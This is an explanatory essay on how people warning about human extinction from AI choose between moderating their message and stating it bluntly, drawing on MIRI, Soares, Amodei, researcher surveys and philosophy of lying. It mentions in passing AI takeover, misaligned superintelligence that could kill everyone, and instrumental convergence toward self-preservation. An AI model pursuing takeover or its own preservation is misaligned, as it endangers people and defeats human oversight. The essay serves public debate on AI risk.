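# Strategic Moderation and Blunt Candor in Warning About Human Extinction from AI

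## What the disagreement is about

Some people who study artificial intelligence think that machines far more capable than humans could kill everyone or permanently take away humanity's control over its future. They disagree about how to warn others of this risk. Some practise strategic moderation, which means stating less risk than they believe, naming a milder harm, or asking for less than they think necessary, so that politicians and the public will take them seriously. Others practise blunt candor and state their full estimate, the harm they fear most and the remedy they think necessary, whatever the audience is used to hearing.

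The most prominent advocate of candor is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Few moderates say openly that they soften their warnings, so much of the testimony about them comes from their critics. In its *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, the institute claimed that many people at more pragmatic organizations agree with it in private but "say the watered-down version of the message" in public. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026, made a similar charge against the industry. He wrote in a post, reproduced by Zeteo in *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" and express fear elsewhere.

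### One briefing, written twice

Suppose an adviser in Washington has twenty minutes with a legislator whose committee handles technology. She has followed the arguments for years, and privately she puts the chance that AI causes human extinction at 40%. If she moderates, she might say this:

> "The next generation of AI models brings some serious tail risks. I'd watch biology in particular. Within a few years, a model might help a small group make a dangerous virus. It's unlikely, but the damage would be bad enough to deserve your attention. A sensible first step would be a bill requiring the biggest developers to publish their safety tests once a year."

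If she is blunt, she might say this:

> "I think there's about a 40% chance that AI kills everybody, you and me included. Several companies are trying to build machines that outthink people at everything, and none of them knows how to control one. I don't think we should let anyone do it. I'd ask you to work for an international agreement that stops it."

Everything she says in the first briefing may be true, and she may well worry about viruses. But the legislator will not learn that she thinks humanity's chance of survival is only slightly better than even.

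The briefings differ in the probability, the harm and the policy they present. One says only that an event is "unlikely", names an epidemic as the harm, and calls for annual paperwork. The other gives a 40% probability for a different event, names the death of everyone as the harm, and calls for an international halt. They hardly differ in tone, since she could deliver either one calmly or as a rant.

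These four things can vary independently, though people who argue about candor often treat them as a single choice between being timid and being frank. She could say 40% and then ask only for the reporting bill, because she thinks it is all this legislator can deliver this year. She could name extinction without giving a probability. Someone with a much lower estimate, say 5%, could sincerely demand the worldwide halt on the ground that nobody should run a 5% risk of killing everyone.

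The most widely cited public warning about human extinction from AI combines candor with moderation. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a ..." *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) lists among its signatories the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. The statement is as blunt about the harm as anything MIRI has written, but its tone is restrained, and it contains no probability and no policy more specific than "priority". Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2% and someone who puts it at 90% could both sign it without misrepresenting their views, which probably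 helps explain why so many people signed.

Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argued for candor in terms of courage in his 2025 essay *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*. He accused many people in AI policy of cowardice, and explained in a footnote that he meant "the content, not the tone or demeanor". He granted that seeming arrogant annoys listeners and can cause a backlash.

Soares's test for whether a statement is cowardly compares what a person says with what that person believes, so nobody can apply it from a transcript alone. In the comments under the essay, Soares calls a remark that terrorists might use AI to make bioweapons cowardly when it is "spoken by someone who thinks the danger from superintelligence is pressing" (superintelligence being AI that surpasses the best humans at practically everything). The same remark would be candid from a biologist whose main fear is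 bioweapons. Soares also considers it courageous for a developer to say that all the AI companies should ideally close, and that he is building superintelligence anyway because he expects to do it better than others would, though the developer's conduct may be a bit cowardly.

His complaint is mostly about which harm people name. He describes a dinner with an elected official at which he urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest claim they made was that future AIs might help Iranians work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied with a much bigger worry, that superintelligence might wipe out humanity and that the process could start within three years. One dinner, described by an interested party, is weak evidence about officials in general. But it is a clear example of moderating only the harm named, because the remark about Iran
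 included no false probability and no policy.

Soares does open the essay with advice about tone. He says that listeners notice when a speaker is ashamed of a belief and treat the belief accordingly. A speaker could follow this advice fully and still moderate everything else. One commenter strongly agreed with it but rejected MIRI's conclusion that superintelligence would kill everyone. This commenter proposed stating without embarrassment a milder position, which the commenter honestly held, that the threat is real and society should do more about it. Another thought that speakers should state their concerns plainly but not act as if contested claims were obvious, because listeners then wonder whether the speaker takes them for idiots.

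A person's estimate of the risk also doesn't determine which policy they support, and some of the sharper exchanges under *A case for courage* were about this. Soares wanted people to stop agonizing over whether the risk is 25% or 90% and to say that the whole race is reckless and should stop. A commenter on the 25% side replied that he could not honestly say so without specifying what kind of stop he meant, because a coalition to halt AI might in many cases make matters worse. He compared such a coalition to the Iranian leftists who were sure that the Shah's regime had to end but had not considered how it might end. Another participant answered that many people in the field would stop the race if they could, yet tell outsiders that stopping is naive, and so leave out the most important part of what they think. The first commenter admitted that he had sometimes made that mistake. He still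 seems right that a person can believe the risk is large and decline to demand a halt without hiding their views.

### The Overton window

The moderate adviser is trying to stay inside the Overton window, the range of positions that a person can hold in public at a given time without others dismissing them as extreme. Joseph Overton, of the Mackinac Center for Public Policy, a free-market think tank in Michigan, developed the idea in the 1990s. He used it more narrowly than people do now, ranking the possible policies on an issue by how much freedom they left people and marking the range that a politician could support and still win elections. In the AI debate, people apply the term to claims about danger as well as to policies, which makes it easy to forget that a legislator may react differently to each. He might hear a 40% estimate of the danger calmly but think a worldwide ban absurd,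 or he might like the ban for other reasons and find the estimate embarrassing.

The window describes opinion at one moment but does not explain what moves it. MIRI declared in its communications strategy that it wanted to "shatter" the window, but that goal does not explain how opinion shifts. A few months earlier, in its *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, the institute had credited the shift of 2023 to developments such as the release of ChatGPT, and had called the public statements of Hinton and Bengio apparently pivotal. One of Soares's commenters attributed the later shift in Washington "almost entirely" to AI capabilities getting better. If that commenter is right, our adviser's choice of words affects the window much less than either side supposes. But if the statements of eminent scientists were pivotal, who speaks bluntly may matter as much as whether anyone does.

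### How far informed people differ

Whether 40% is an extreme thing to think is a separate question from whether it is an extreme thing to say. The adviser's 40% is a credence, the probability that a person gives to a claim. Nobody can check it against a frequency, because there is no record of other species that built superintelligence, but one can compare it with the credences of other people who know the field.

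AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has asked for such numbers since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports its 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading venues. One version of the question concerned the chance that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Kestin and Soares, who later adapted the question for an audience at Harvard, report that the 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Half of them said 5% or less, and a minority gave answers high enough to raise the mean to about three times the median. Across several wordings, between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. That variation is one reason for caution, and critics attacked the framing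 of the questions in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

AI Impacts collected answers for its next round in December 2024 but did not publish them until September 2026, 21 months later. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, reports that the group wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies, and analyzed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The median had doubled to 10%, and the mean had risen by about two points to 18.3%. The doubling exaggerates the change, because people answer such questions in round numbers. In the pooled results 51% gave 10% or more, so a slightly different sample could have put the median back below 10%. In the same results 26% gave at least 25%, so our adviser is gloomier than roughly three quarters of the sample. AI Impacts warns that its sample probably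 contains too few researchers from the leading companies.

The same respondents' answers show that an estimate of the chance of extinction does little to settle which harm to name or which policy to demand. When AI Impacts asked what global pace of development would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster one, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. For the next thirty years, 83% saw substantial or extreme cause for concern in AI making false information easier to spread, and 46% saw it in powerful AI with badly set goals. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a University College London survey that asked over 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their worries. Portfolio reports that only 3% named existential risk as their primary concern. This is consistent with the 10% median, since a person can give extinction one chance in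 ten and still think first of something nearer. A speaker who talks to a legislator about deepfakes may therefore be reporting what worries her most.

In a smaller, more recent poll, the online publication Cybernews questioned 103 researchers in the first nine days of October 2026. Playtech reports in *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* that 30.4% found it very plausible, and 33.3% somewhat plausible, that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. The published figures don't include a probability of extinction, and "major risk" could cover many outcomes.

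Expert estimates of existential risk from AI range from effectively zero, for the Turing Award winner Yann LeCun, to 99%, for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, according to Field (2025), *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. In Field's own survey of 111 AI experts, answers fell into two clusters, one of people who see AI as a controllable tool and one of people who expect an uncontrollable agent. This suggests that the differences are not random errors around a shared view. The least worried were also the least familiar with AI safety research. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term refers to the prediction that advanced systems with very different goals would pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. Field interprets this as a gap in knowledge that better communication could fill. That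 may be right, but worried people also have more reason to read the safety literature, and a survey taken once cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

Individual insiders' estimates are harder to compare than they look, because each concerns a different event, deadline or condition. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at about 50%, with no deadline. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly says 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives both estimates. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, says more than 10% within a decade. Financial Express's *‘AI could kill all humans’* reports that this is his personal view and that he rates the risk from today's models as low. A report by the MIT AI Risk Initiative also gives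 a figure of 10%, but according to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*, this is an estimate by more than 270 experts of the chance of over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses within five years, without further safeguards. Such a disaster could leave nearly everyone alive. An adviser who quoted "10%" to a legislator without saying which estimate she meant could badly mislead him in either direction.

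People can give the same estimate of extinction risk in different tones. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more and, as The Jerusalem Post reports in *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, calls that "ridiculously high". Someone else could cite the same 10% to reassure people.

### How the quarrel developed

The argument over candor became public in 2023. In March, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky answered in *TIME* that a pause was not enough. The CAIS statement followed in May. By October, people who shared the fear of extinction were accusing one another of dishonesty for asking governments for less than they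 thought necessary. MIRI announced in January 2024 that policy and communication would probably take priority over its research, and in May it published its aim of persuading the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. Yudkowsky and Soares published their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in September 2025. A year later, the bluntest warnings were coming from inside the companies. Coxon resigned from Anthropic, and Hubinger and others backed him in public. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed, as SMARTmania recounts in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

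## The reasons each side gives

### MIRI's strategy

In the strategy it published in May 2024, MIRI says that legislators work by compromise and expects them to weaken any bill meant to prevent human extinction until it no longer works. It thinks only a worldwide halt would prevent extinction, so it sees little value in a partial one. It therefore wants legislators to understand that building superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill everyone, including their own children, and it expects strong enough laws "if and only if" they do. The halt need not be permanent, and MIRI adds in a footnote that it would be tragic if humanity never built such systems.

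Several people had advised the institute's communications manager, who wrote the strategy, to do the opposite. They said MIRI should stay well inside the Overton window and build credibility without risking any of it by being weird. MIRI declined for three reasons. Many organizations already take the pragmatic approach, so a candid one fills a gap. Audiences are numb to ordinary politics and notice manipulation. Probably most important to MIRI, a halt is such a big request that only the "full unvarnished message" will persuade anyone to grant it.

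These reasons don't all support the same advice. If candor is scarce, some groups should supply it, but the argument weakens with each group that does, so it doesn't give everyone a reason to. The point about motivation applies only to people who want something drastic. An adviser who believes that mandatory safety tests would remove most of the danger can ask for the tests, and she may only need legislators to be moderately worried. The claim about manipulation, if true, gives every speaker a reason to be candid, but MIRI supports it only with its own impression of audiences.

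The institute admits that people may take it less seriously or stop inviting it in the short term, but it is betting that a reputation for straight talk will outlast those reactions. It also says that it is new to communications and is very likely making some mistakes.

MIRI also makes a smaller request, which is for governments and AI companies to install an "off-switch". This means international controls on computing power, and procedures for using them, that would let governments stop dangerous AI development if they decide to. A moderate could make the same request. MIRI's version is candid because it states the full demand alongside the smaller one, so no legislator could mistake the off-switch for all that MIRI wants.

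### Soares's argument

The strategy explained why MIRI would be blunt. Soares wanted others to be blunt too, and he broke his case into separate claims in the comments under his 2025 essay.

Soares first argues that people name a milder harm than the one that motivates them because they think it will be better received. Some advisers protest that they really do care about bioweapons. Soares asks whether they would still put bioweapons first and leave the race to superintelligence for later if the whole world already agreed that the race was suicidal. He bets that they wouldn't. This is a good question for advisers to ask themselves, but nobody else can answer it for them, and judging by surveys of AI researchers, some would honestly answer yes.

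Soares also thinks that the supposedly palatable concern is often no easier to accept than a warning about extinction. His evidence is mostly the dinner at which an elected official was more frightened than the guests. More useful evidence came from a commenter who had spent about a year as an organizer at PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt. The organizer had hoped that people who joined for other reasons would later come to worry about extinction, much as people who go vegan for the environment often come to accept the moral arguments. But when the organizer persuaded the leaders of a Facebook group of 80,000 artists opposed to generative AI to share PauseAI's material, it "literally got zero uptake". Media campaigns about copyright also drew little attention. The organizer now wants all campaigning to emphasize extinction first, including protests about narrower matters such as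 a company's broken safety commitments.

The indirect approach failed in that case, and the person who reported the failure had expected it to work. But nobody tried the extinction message on the same artists, who might have ignored that too.

Soares thinks that raising a milder concern does harm even when it goes over well. If an adviser has twenty minutes with a legislator and talks about viruses, she has no time left to talk about superintelligence. A legislator who hears about a grave danger and then a request for annual reports may conclude that annual reports could handle the danger. Soares thinks SB 1047, California's failed AI safety bill, gave people that impression. Another legislator might dislike regulating business but be willing to fear superintelligence. If he hears only about regulation, the adviser has turned a possible ally into an opponent. And if she returns next year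 to say that everyone is on track to die, she will have to explain why she didn't mention it the first time.

He adds that listeners notice a mismatch. People who believed that everyone was about to die would hardly ask for paperwork, so either the fear or the request looks insincere. This gives a mechanism for MIRI's claim about manipulation, but it is still a guess about what legislators notice. They often see small requests from people with large worries, and they may attribute a modest bill to realism.

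Understating the probability can also weaken a warning, according to an exchange in the same comments. People often hear that they should act on a tiny chance because the consequences would be enormous, and they have learned to ignore such appeals. An adviser who believes in a 40% risk but says "even if it's unlikely" makes her argument sound like one of them. Soares objects to the word "risks" for a similar reason. A passenger who proposes a discussion of "gravity risks" while the car speeds towards a cliff has not described the situation. He thinks that vague language also lets a speaker treat the danger as tiny at some times and large at others.

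Finally, Soares suspects that people confuse "I'd be uncomfortable saying this" with "this would go over poorly", and that when they do try saying it, their shame spoils the attempt and confirms their caution. This may well happen, but the claim makes his view hard to test, because he can attribute any blunt briefing that goes badly to the speaker's embarrassment. He acknowledges the general problem, noting that he and a friend who helped write SB 1047 each took the bill's fate as support for what they already thought. He puts more weight on the advance praise for his book, which surprised them both.

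Soares suggests telling a senator what one believes, offering to discuss the reasons, and cooperating in the meantime wherever their interests overlap. This somewhat weakens the moderate case, since a blunt adviser can still support a modest bill.

### The moderate case

Much of what moderates recommend is ordinary advice about persuasion, and Soares accepts part of it. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, argued with him at length in the comments under *A case for courage*. Shlegeris thinks a speaker should keep track of whether the audience already agrees with each claim, disagrees with it, would agree as soon as they considered it, or has never thought about it. For instance, he tries to signal that "AI is a huge deal" is easier to accept than the idea that an AI might want to take people's stuff, so that the listener can object without feeling foolish. He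 mentions that a blogger once criticized one of his own talks for treating strange beliefs as obvious.

Soares agreed that it is usually helpful and kind to model what the other person believes. An adviser could follow all of this advice and still get to her 40% within the twenty minutes. The two sides disagree when fitting the message to the listener means replacing one belief with another. Shlegeris took the strong version of Soares's thesis to be that people should always present an issue as they see it themselves, whoever is listening, and called that "obviously false". He said it might be good advice for Soares, and perhaps for many of the people they both know.

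The advice to save up credibility has a sensible basis. A legislator can't check a forecast about superintelligence, so he judges the adviser by whether the rest of what she says seems sound. If she opens with the claim he finds hardest to believe, he may dismiss everything after it. One commenter on Soares's essay described two ways advocates can fail. They can get into an argument, lose it, and end up with ridicule and powerful new enemies, or they can have impressive endorsements and no opponents but be ignored by politicians who are too busy to care. Boldness reduces the risk of being ignored but raises the risk of losing the argument. The commenter favored boldness because being ignored seemed the bigger danger in 2025, but that could change once politicians are paying attention.

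Moderates also want allies who don't share their main fear. A biomedicine graduate in the same discussion argued for starting with jobs, deepfakes and concentrated power, which people can already see, and raising extinction once there is some momentum. The graduate expected people to "blankly stare" if campaigners opened with a machine that could take the planet apart. Repeated dire warnings also wear people out when they feel unable to do anything. The PauseAI organizer's comment was a reply to this one, and the graduate conceded some ground after reading it.

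Blunt criticism can also break coalitions by driving away allies that a campaign needs. Scott Alexander, a widely read blogger who shares much of MIRI's alarm, wants people to pursue many desperate strategies at once in the hope that one works. He accused MIRI and some PauseAI supporters of trying to "sabotage every other strategy in the portfolio". Rob Bensinger, who works on communications at MIRI, asked how his tweets could do that, and whether a key researcher at Anthropic was going to get depressed and quit because MIRI said that all the AI companies were behaving atrociously. Bensinger has a point that criticism is not sabotage, but Alexander said that attacks like these made him feel less willing to support the campaign for a pause.

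Another argument for moderation is that partial measures do some good, whatever their effect on the conversation. Shlegeris thought that SB 1047 would have reduced the risk of an AI takeover, although it fell far short of the regulation he wanted. He also thought a stricter version would have been less likely to pass. *Simulating the rest of the political disagreement*, a post by someone reconsidering an argument for drastic action, grants that it may be better to cut the risk from 70% to 35% by means that are more likely to work. If such measures had a 40% chance of adoption, they would reduce the risk by an average of 14 percentage points. A halt that brought the risk down to 5% would reduce it by 65 points, so it would need more than about a one-in-five chance of adoption to be the better goal.

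The calculation depends on her having to choose between asking for the halt and asking for the partial measures. If asking for the halt makes the partial measures more likely, she should ask for both, and if it discredits them, asking for the halt is harder to justify. The calculation also depends on the partial measures working. According to the post, the halving is more plausible if AI can be made safe without a pause of six years or more, a premise MIRI would not accept.

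Some moderates hold back from demanding a halt because they fear how it might turn out. The commenter who drew the comparison with the Iranian leftists would not even call the race "unacceptable by any normal standards of risk management". He thinks there is no normal standard for the future of humanity, and that the phrase is as silly as it would have been in a British or American debate about entering the Second World War. *Some of the ways the IABIED plan can backfire*, a forum post about the halt that Yudkowsky and Soares propose in their book, describes how a ban could fail to stop superintelligence and only let someone else, perhaps an underground lab, build it first. Companies could also race harder before a ban took full effect, because governments would adopt it gradually.

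How much this matters depends on how high a person already thinks the risk is. Suppose that a halt would lower the risk to 5% if it held and raise it to 90% if a secret lab won. Someone who now puts the risk at 25% should want the halt only if the chance of a secret lab winning is below about 24%. For someone who puts the risk at 80%, that threshold rises to about 88%. So the commenter is cautious because of his estimate, and much of MIRI's impatience with his caution comes from having a higher one.

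### Amodei's criticism of alarm, and the reply

The most prominent attack on alarmist warnings came from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which builds the technology. On January 26, 2026, he published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a long essay about AI's dangers that Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended more for its remedies than for its warnings. Amodei asks people to "avoid doomerism", by which he means both the belief that doom is inevitable, which he calls false and self-fulfilling, and any "quasi-religious" way of thinking about the danger. He says that in 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible voices became prominent, often through sensational social media accounts, and that they used language from religion or science fiction and demanded extreme action that the evidence didn't justify. He thinks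 this made a backlash inevitable, and that the issue stalled because it became a cultural quarrel. By 2025 and 2026, he says, politicians were thinking about AI's opportunities instead, even though the real danger had come closer.

He therefore wants limited rules for now, each as simple and light as possible. He thinks there is a "decent chance" that much stronger action will become necessary, but he wants stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger first. He points out that rules can backfire and can coerce people who doubt the risks and may turn out to be right.

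In the essay, Amodei moderates his policy requests and his tone, but not the harm he describes. He discusses AI models that decide to exterminate humanity, calls it absurd to shrug off the danger, and hopes to "jolt people awake". His modest requests also follow partly from his beliefs. He does not think theory shows that AI systems will even probably be misaligned, meaning that they end up with goals that conflict with ours, and he says humanity's odds are good if it acts decisively and carefully.

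His history is less convincing. Alarm came before politicians shifted their focus to AI's opportunities, but so did a great deal of commercial success and growing worry about Chinese competition, and either could have caused the shift on its own. He may be right that shrill warnings made things worse, but he doesn't show that they did.

MIRI's staff and their allies replied quickly. In *What Dario Amodei Misses In "The Adolescence of Technology"*, Shapira interviewed MIRI's Harlan Stewart. They discussed whether Amodei was moving the Overton window the wrong way, and whether he was arguing against a straw man by treating pessimists as if they thought doom was inevitable. Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that Amodei attacks anyone who speaks too plainly so that he can look like the sensible middle.

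Bensinger's reply is the most detailed. He points out that Amodei calls pessimism about controlling AI self-fulfilling but dismisses cooperation with China, where pessimism could much more easily be self-fulfilling. His larger complaint is about which statements Anthropic makes prominent. Amodei once said on stage that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", and defenders cite this as candor. Bensinger answers that nobody outside the field knows what the phrase means, and that Amodei gave the number only because an interviewer asked. He would judge a company by its average statement, giving more weight to the statements it displays more prominently. By that measure, he thinks Anthropic sounds like a normal business talking about responsibility.

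He also quotes Amodei telling lawmakers that long-term risks are abstract and distant, and that "it may be best to approach them indirectly by addressing more imminent risks". That would give legislators some practice on smaller problems. This is a respectable reason for moderation and would suit a danger thirty years off, but in the January essay Amodei wrote that AI more capable than Nobel laureates in most fields could be one or two years away. Bensinger is right that a person with that forecast shouldn't call the danger distant.

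Bensinger quotes another safety researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, who wishes Amodei would separate what a reasonable government should do from what he thinks can happen with so little political will. Greenblatt guesses that Amodei would favor very strong action if the will existed. If so, readers who take "limited rules" as his view of what the danger requires come away with a false belief. The essay also allows the reading that Amodei means the phrase literally, in which case he hasn't moderated his view at all. In September 2026 he did ask for a slower pace, and a moderate could say the approach should work this way, with requests growing as the evidence does.

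Critics can also mistake disagreement for moderation. After reading the philosopher William MacAskill's short review of the MIRI book, Bensinger thought MacAskill was fairly content with how things were going. Shlegeris told him this was a ridiculous straw man. He understood MacAskill to put the chance of an AI takeover at perhaps 5%, to think that risk far too high, and to consider the companies reckless. Bensinger has also apologized for making his criticism of one group of moderates sound more sweeping than he intended, and he accepts that many of them hold reasonable views. MIRI's staff sometimes misjudge what others think, which is a reason to be more cautious about the institute's claim that people elsewhere privately agree with it.

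In a comment on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MacAskill expressed some sympathy for the criticism that his review lacked the right mood, because many readers wouldn't know his wider views. He readily added that the current situation is crazy and that the option to slow AI down later would be extremely valuable. He hadn't hidden these views, but a man who works on AI risk full time had still thought he was nearly at ease, and a legislator would probably make the same mistake.

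The advocates of candor disagree among themselves about polarization. One commenter under Soares's essay wanted campaigners to call the people who build AI evil, and to shame and ostracize them, arguing that nobody believes a parent who says someone is threatening the children but stays friends with that person. Another agreed that much of the work was evil but warned that condemning individuals prevents gradual changes of mind. The first replied that polarization was the goal, and that campaigners should pursue it while there was still some moral leverage. Amodei's warning won't persuade someone who wants the backlash, but it should worry Soares, because his plan needs politicians of both parties to agree.

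### The charge that extinction talk serves the industry

Some critics of the AI companies reject both the tactful warning and the blunt one. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch, compares AI executives with the cigarette executives who met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953. The tobacco companies fended off regulation by asking for more research into present harms, and he argues that AI companies do so by talking about future harms. In his view, this talk makes discrimination and deepfakes look small and suggests that only the companies building such powerful machines can control them.

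His evidence is mostly about timing. American government documents from 2016 and European Commission documents from 2021 listed AI's risks without mentioning the collapse of society. In September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the CAIS statement on extinction, praised the American companies' voluntary rules seconds later, and within months was pushing to weaken much of the EU's AI Act. He also notes that executives such as Elon Musk called for a moratorium on new models in March 2023 and then did not observe it. The news site Quartz expressed a similar suspicion, describing Amodei's January essay as a warning from "a podium built out of venture capital".

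The sequence is suggestive, but ChatGPT also appeared between 2021 and 2023 and gave officials a separate reason to revise their lists. Kayser-Bril himself doubts that the executives agreed on the strategy in a secret meeting. He thinks they more likely saw how well the story worked and pushed ahead with it. The AI Impacts surveys show that the fear is not confined to the industry, and a warning that profits an executive may still be true. Experiments can test the separate question of whether the talk draws attention away from present harms.

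The charge is hardest to make against MIRI, which wants the companies to stop, because a firm that hoped to escape regulation would be unlikely to sponsor a campaign to shut it down worldwide. It fits much better an executive who says that his product might end civilization and that he can be trusted with it. Bensinger objects to that message as strongly as Kayser-Bril does. A moderate adviser can face the charge too. If she describes a grave danger and then proposes rules that the biggest companies could easily accept, a suspicious legislator may decide that she is working for them. Soares reports, for example, that J.D. Vance said regulation would entrench the established technology firms.

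### Where the two sides' predictions differ

Part of the quarrel is about how dangerous AI is and whether anything short of a halt would help, which no study of communication can settle. The rest consists of predictions about listeners and legislatures:

- Soares expects officials to take a plain statement about extinction at least as well as a milder warning, provided that the speaker isn't ashamed of it. Moderates expect many of them to stop listening.
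- If people join a campaign because of jobs or deepfakes, moderates think that some will go on to worry about extinction. The PauseAI organizer's experience suggests that few join in the first place.
- MIRI believes that audiences can tell when a speaker is holding back, and trust that speaker less. If they can't tell, moderation costs much less than MIRI thinks.
- Over several years, MIRI expects blunt speakers to regain any credibility they lose at first, and Soares expects moderates to lose theirs once they start saying more. Moderates expect to have kept their place in the room.
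- Amodei predicts that sensational warnings and extreme demands will polarize the issue and produce gridlock. Soares thinks that the modest version has already polarized it, because politicians mistook it for ordinary regulation of an industry.
- A weak law might lead to a stronger one, or legislators might pass it and consider the matter closed.
- MIRI thinks that having drastic proposals in public debate helps, even if they aren't popular. Alexander fears that the people who make them will spend their influence attacking other safety advocates.
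- Shlegeris credits the recent change in Washington almost entirely to better AI. Soares gives more of the credit to people who spoke bluntly there.

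## When tempering a stated risk is dishonest

In October 2023 Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, of the London AI company Conjecture, published the essay *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*. When they discussed a halt to AI progress with researchers, investors and politicians, they kept meeting people who said a halt would be great but was infeasible. These people therefore backed something milder in public, without saying that they would prefer a halt. They were careful to avoid outright falsehoods, but Leahy and Alfour still called them liars, because they defined lying as hiding a belief "in ways that predictably leads people to believe false things", whatever the intention.

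Leahy and Alfour mainly criticized public support for responsible scaling policies, in which an AI company promises to add safeguards, or to pause, once its models reach certain capabilities. They claimed that many safety researchers who publicly praised these policies privately thought a saner world would already have stopped. This mattered to them because outsiders consider how many experts hold each view. People had often told them that they were in the minority and that most of the AI safety community saw an acceptable way to keep going. If they were right about what the researchers believed, the public praise did real harm, whether or not it counts as lying, because legislators who want to know how worried the experts are must rely mostly on what they say in public.

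Several commenters doubted that the researchers believed this. One, who was friendly with many of the groups under attack, roughly estimated the chance of doom at 35%, or 25% if an executive order paused scaling in 2024. They thought it would fall to 5% if a good regulator enforced something like the scaling policies by law, and to 3% if the whole world paused AI, including the hardware, for ten years or more. Someone with those estimates can sincerely prefer strong regulation, since it would reduce the risk nearly as much as a worldwide pause and much more than a pause on scaling alone. But the 5% estimate depends on legal enforcement, and the companies were only making promises.

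Another commenter said they would press a magic button to stop progress towards human-level AI for fifty years, but thought a generic government pause would be bad policy.

The most direct reply to Leahy and Alfour came from a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum, who argued that advocating a second-best policy isn't dishonest. In the critic's example, someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can honestly campaign for $15 because it can pass, as long as they don't misrepresent their preference for $20 elsewhere. The commenter with the rough numbers similarly pointed to people who call for fewer nuclear weapons without adding that world peace would be better still.

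This principle seems right. But everyone already knows that arms controllers would like world peace, so their silence about it misleads nobody. The commenter conceded that there is probably less common knowledge about AI. An expert's praise for a scaling policy can therefore give the same impression that Soares feared modest bills would give.

The critic also objected to the word "lie", which people don't generally use for hiding a belief, and suggested "mislead" instead. Alfour later explained that he calls anything a lie if it predictably makes people more wrong about the world or about what the speaker thinks. His definition covers omissions and even accidents. He allowed that some lies are justified, such as one told to a murderer about where a friend is hiding. One reader asked who has to be able to predict the error, since a listener who could predict it would discount the statement.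 Another invited him to publish his five most controversial political opinions, because keeping them back would be a lie of omission. Alfour had already partly answered this by saying that people may protect their private lives, and that standards should be far higher when the subject is human extinction. That is sensible, but it means that hiding a belief is wrong only when the listener has some claim to know it.

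### Lying, misleading and keeping quiet

Philosophers usually define lying more narrowly. In *Lying, Misleading, and Negligent Falsehood*, Saul (2021) defines lying as knowingly saying something false in order to deceive, and deliberately misleading as saying something true in order to lead the audience to a false belief. For example, someone who is not an expert on statistics lies if they claim to be one, but misleads if they suggest expertise by mentioning that they appeared on a United Nations statistical panel.

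According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, nobody can lie by omission, because a lie requires a statement. But *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying* counts deliberately withholding information as deception when it misleads the uninformed person into a false conclusion.

Whether lying is worse than misleading is a separate, moral question, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia. Saul (2012), in *Just go ahead and lie*, argues that misleading someone is generally no better than lying to them. *Lying, Misleading, and Dishonesty* contrasts her view with that of Seana Shiffrin, who holds that lying is wrong in a distinctive way. A common argument for judging misleading less harshly is that the listener draws the false conclusion himself and so bears part of the blame. The Cambridge philosopher Stephen John (2018), in *Scientific deceit*, replies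 that this makes sense only if the listener could reasonably be expected to notice the deception. Most people can't tell when a scientist is misleading them. A legislator with twenty minutes is in the same position with an adviser on AI, so having said nothing false does little to excuse the adviser.

### Five things the adviser could say

Suppose that the legislator asks our adviser how dangerous AI is, and that she puts the chance of extinction at 40%.

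If she says "about 5%", she is lying, because she thinks the figure is wrong and wants him to take it for her estimate. She could truthfully say instead that the median researcher in a 2023 survey gave 5%. But if she offers that as her answer, she deliberately leaves him with the same false belief.

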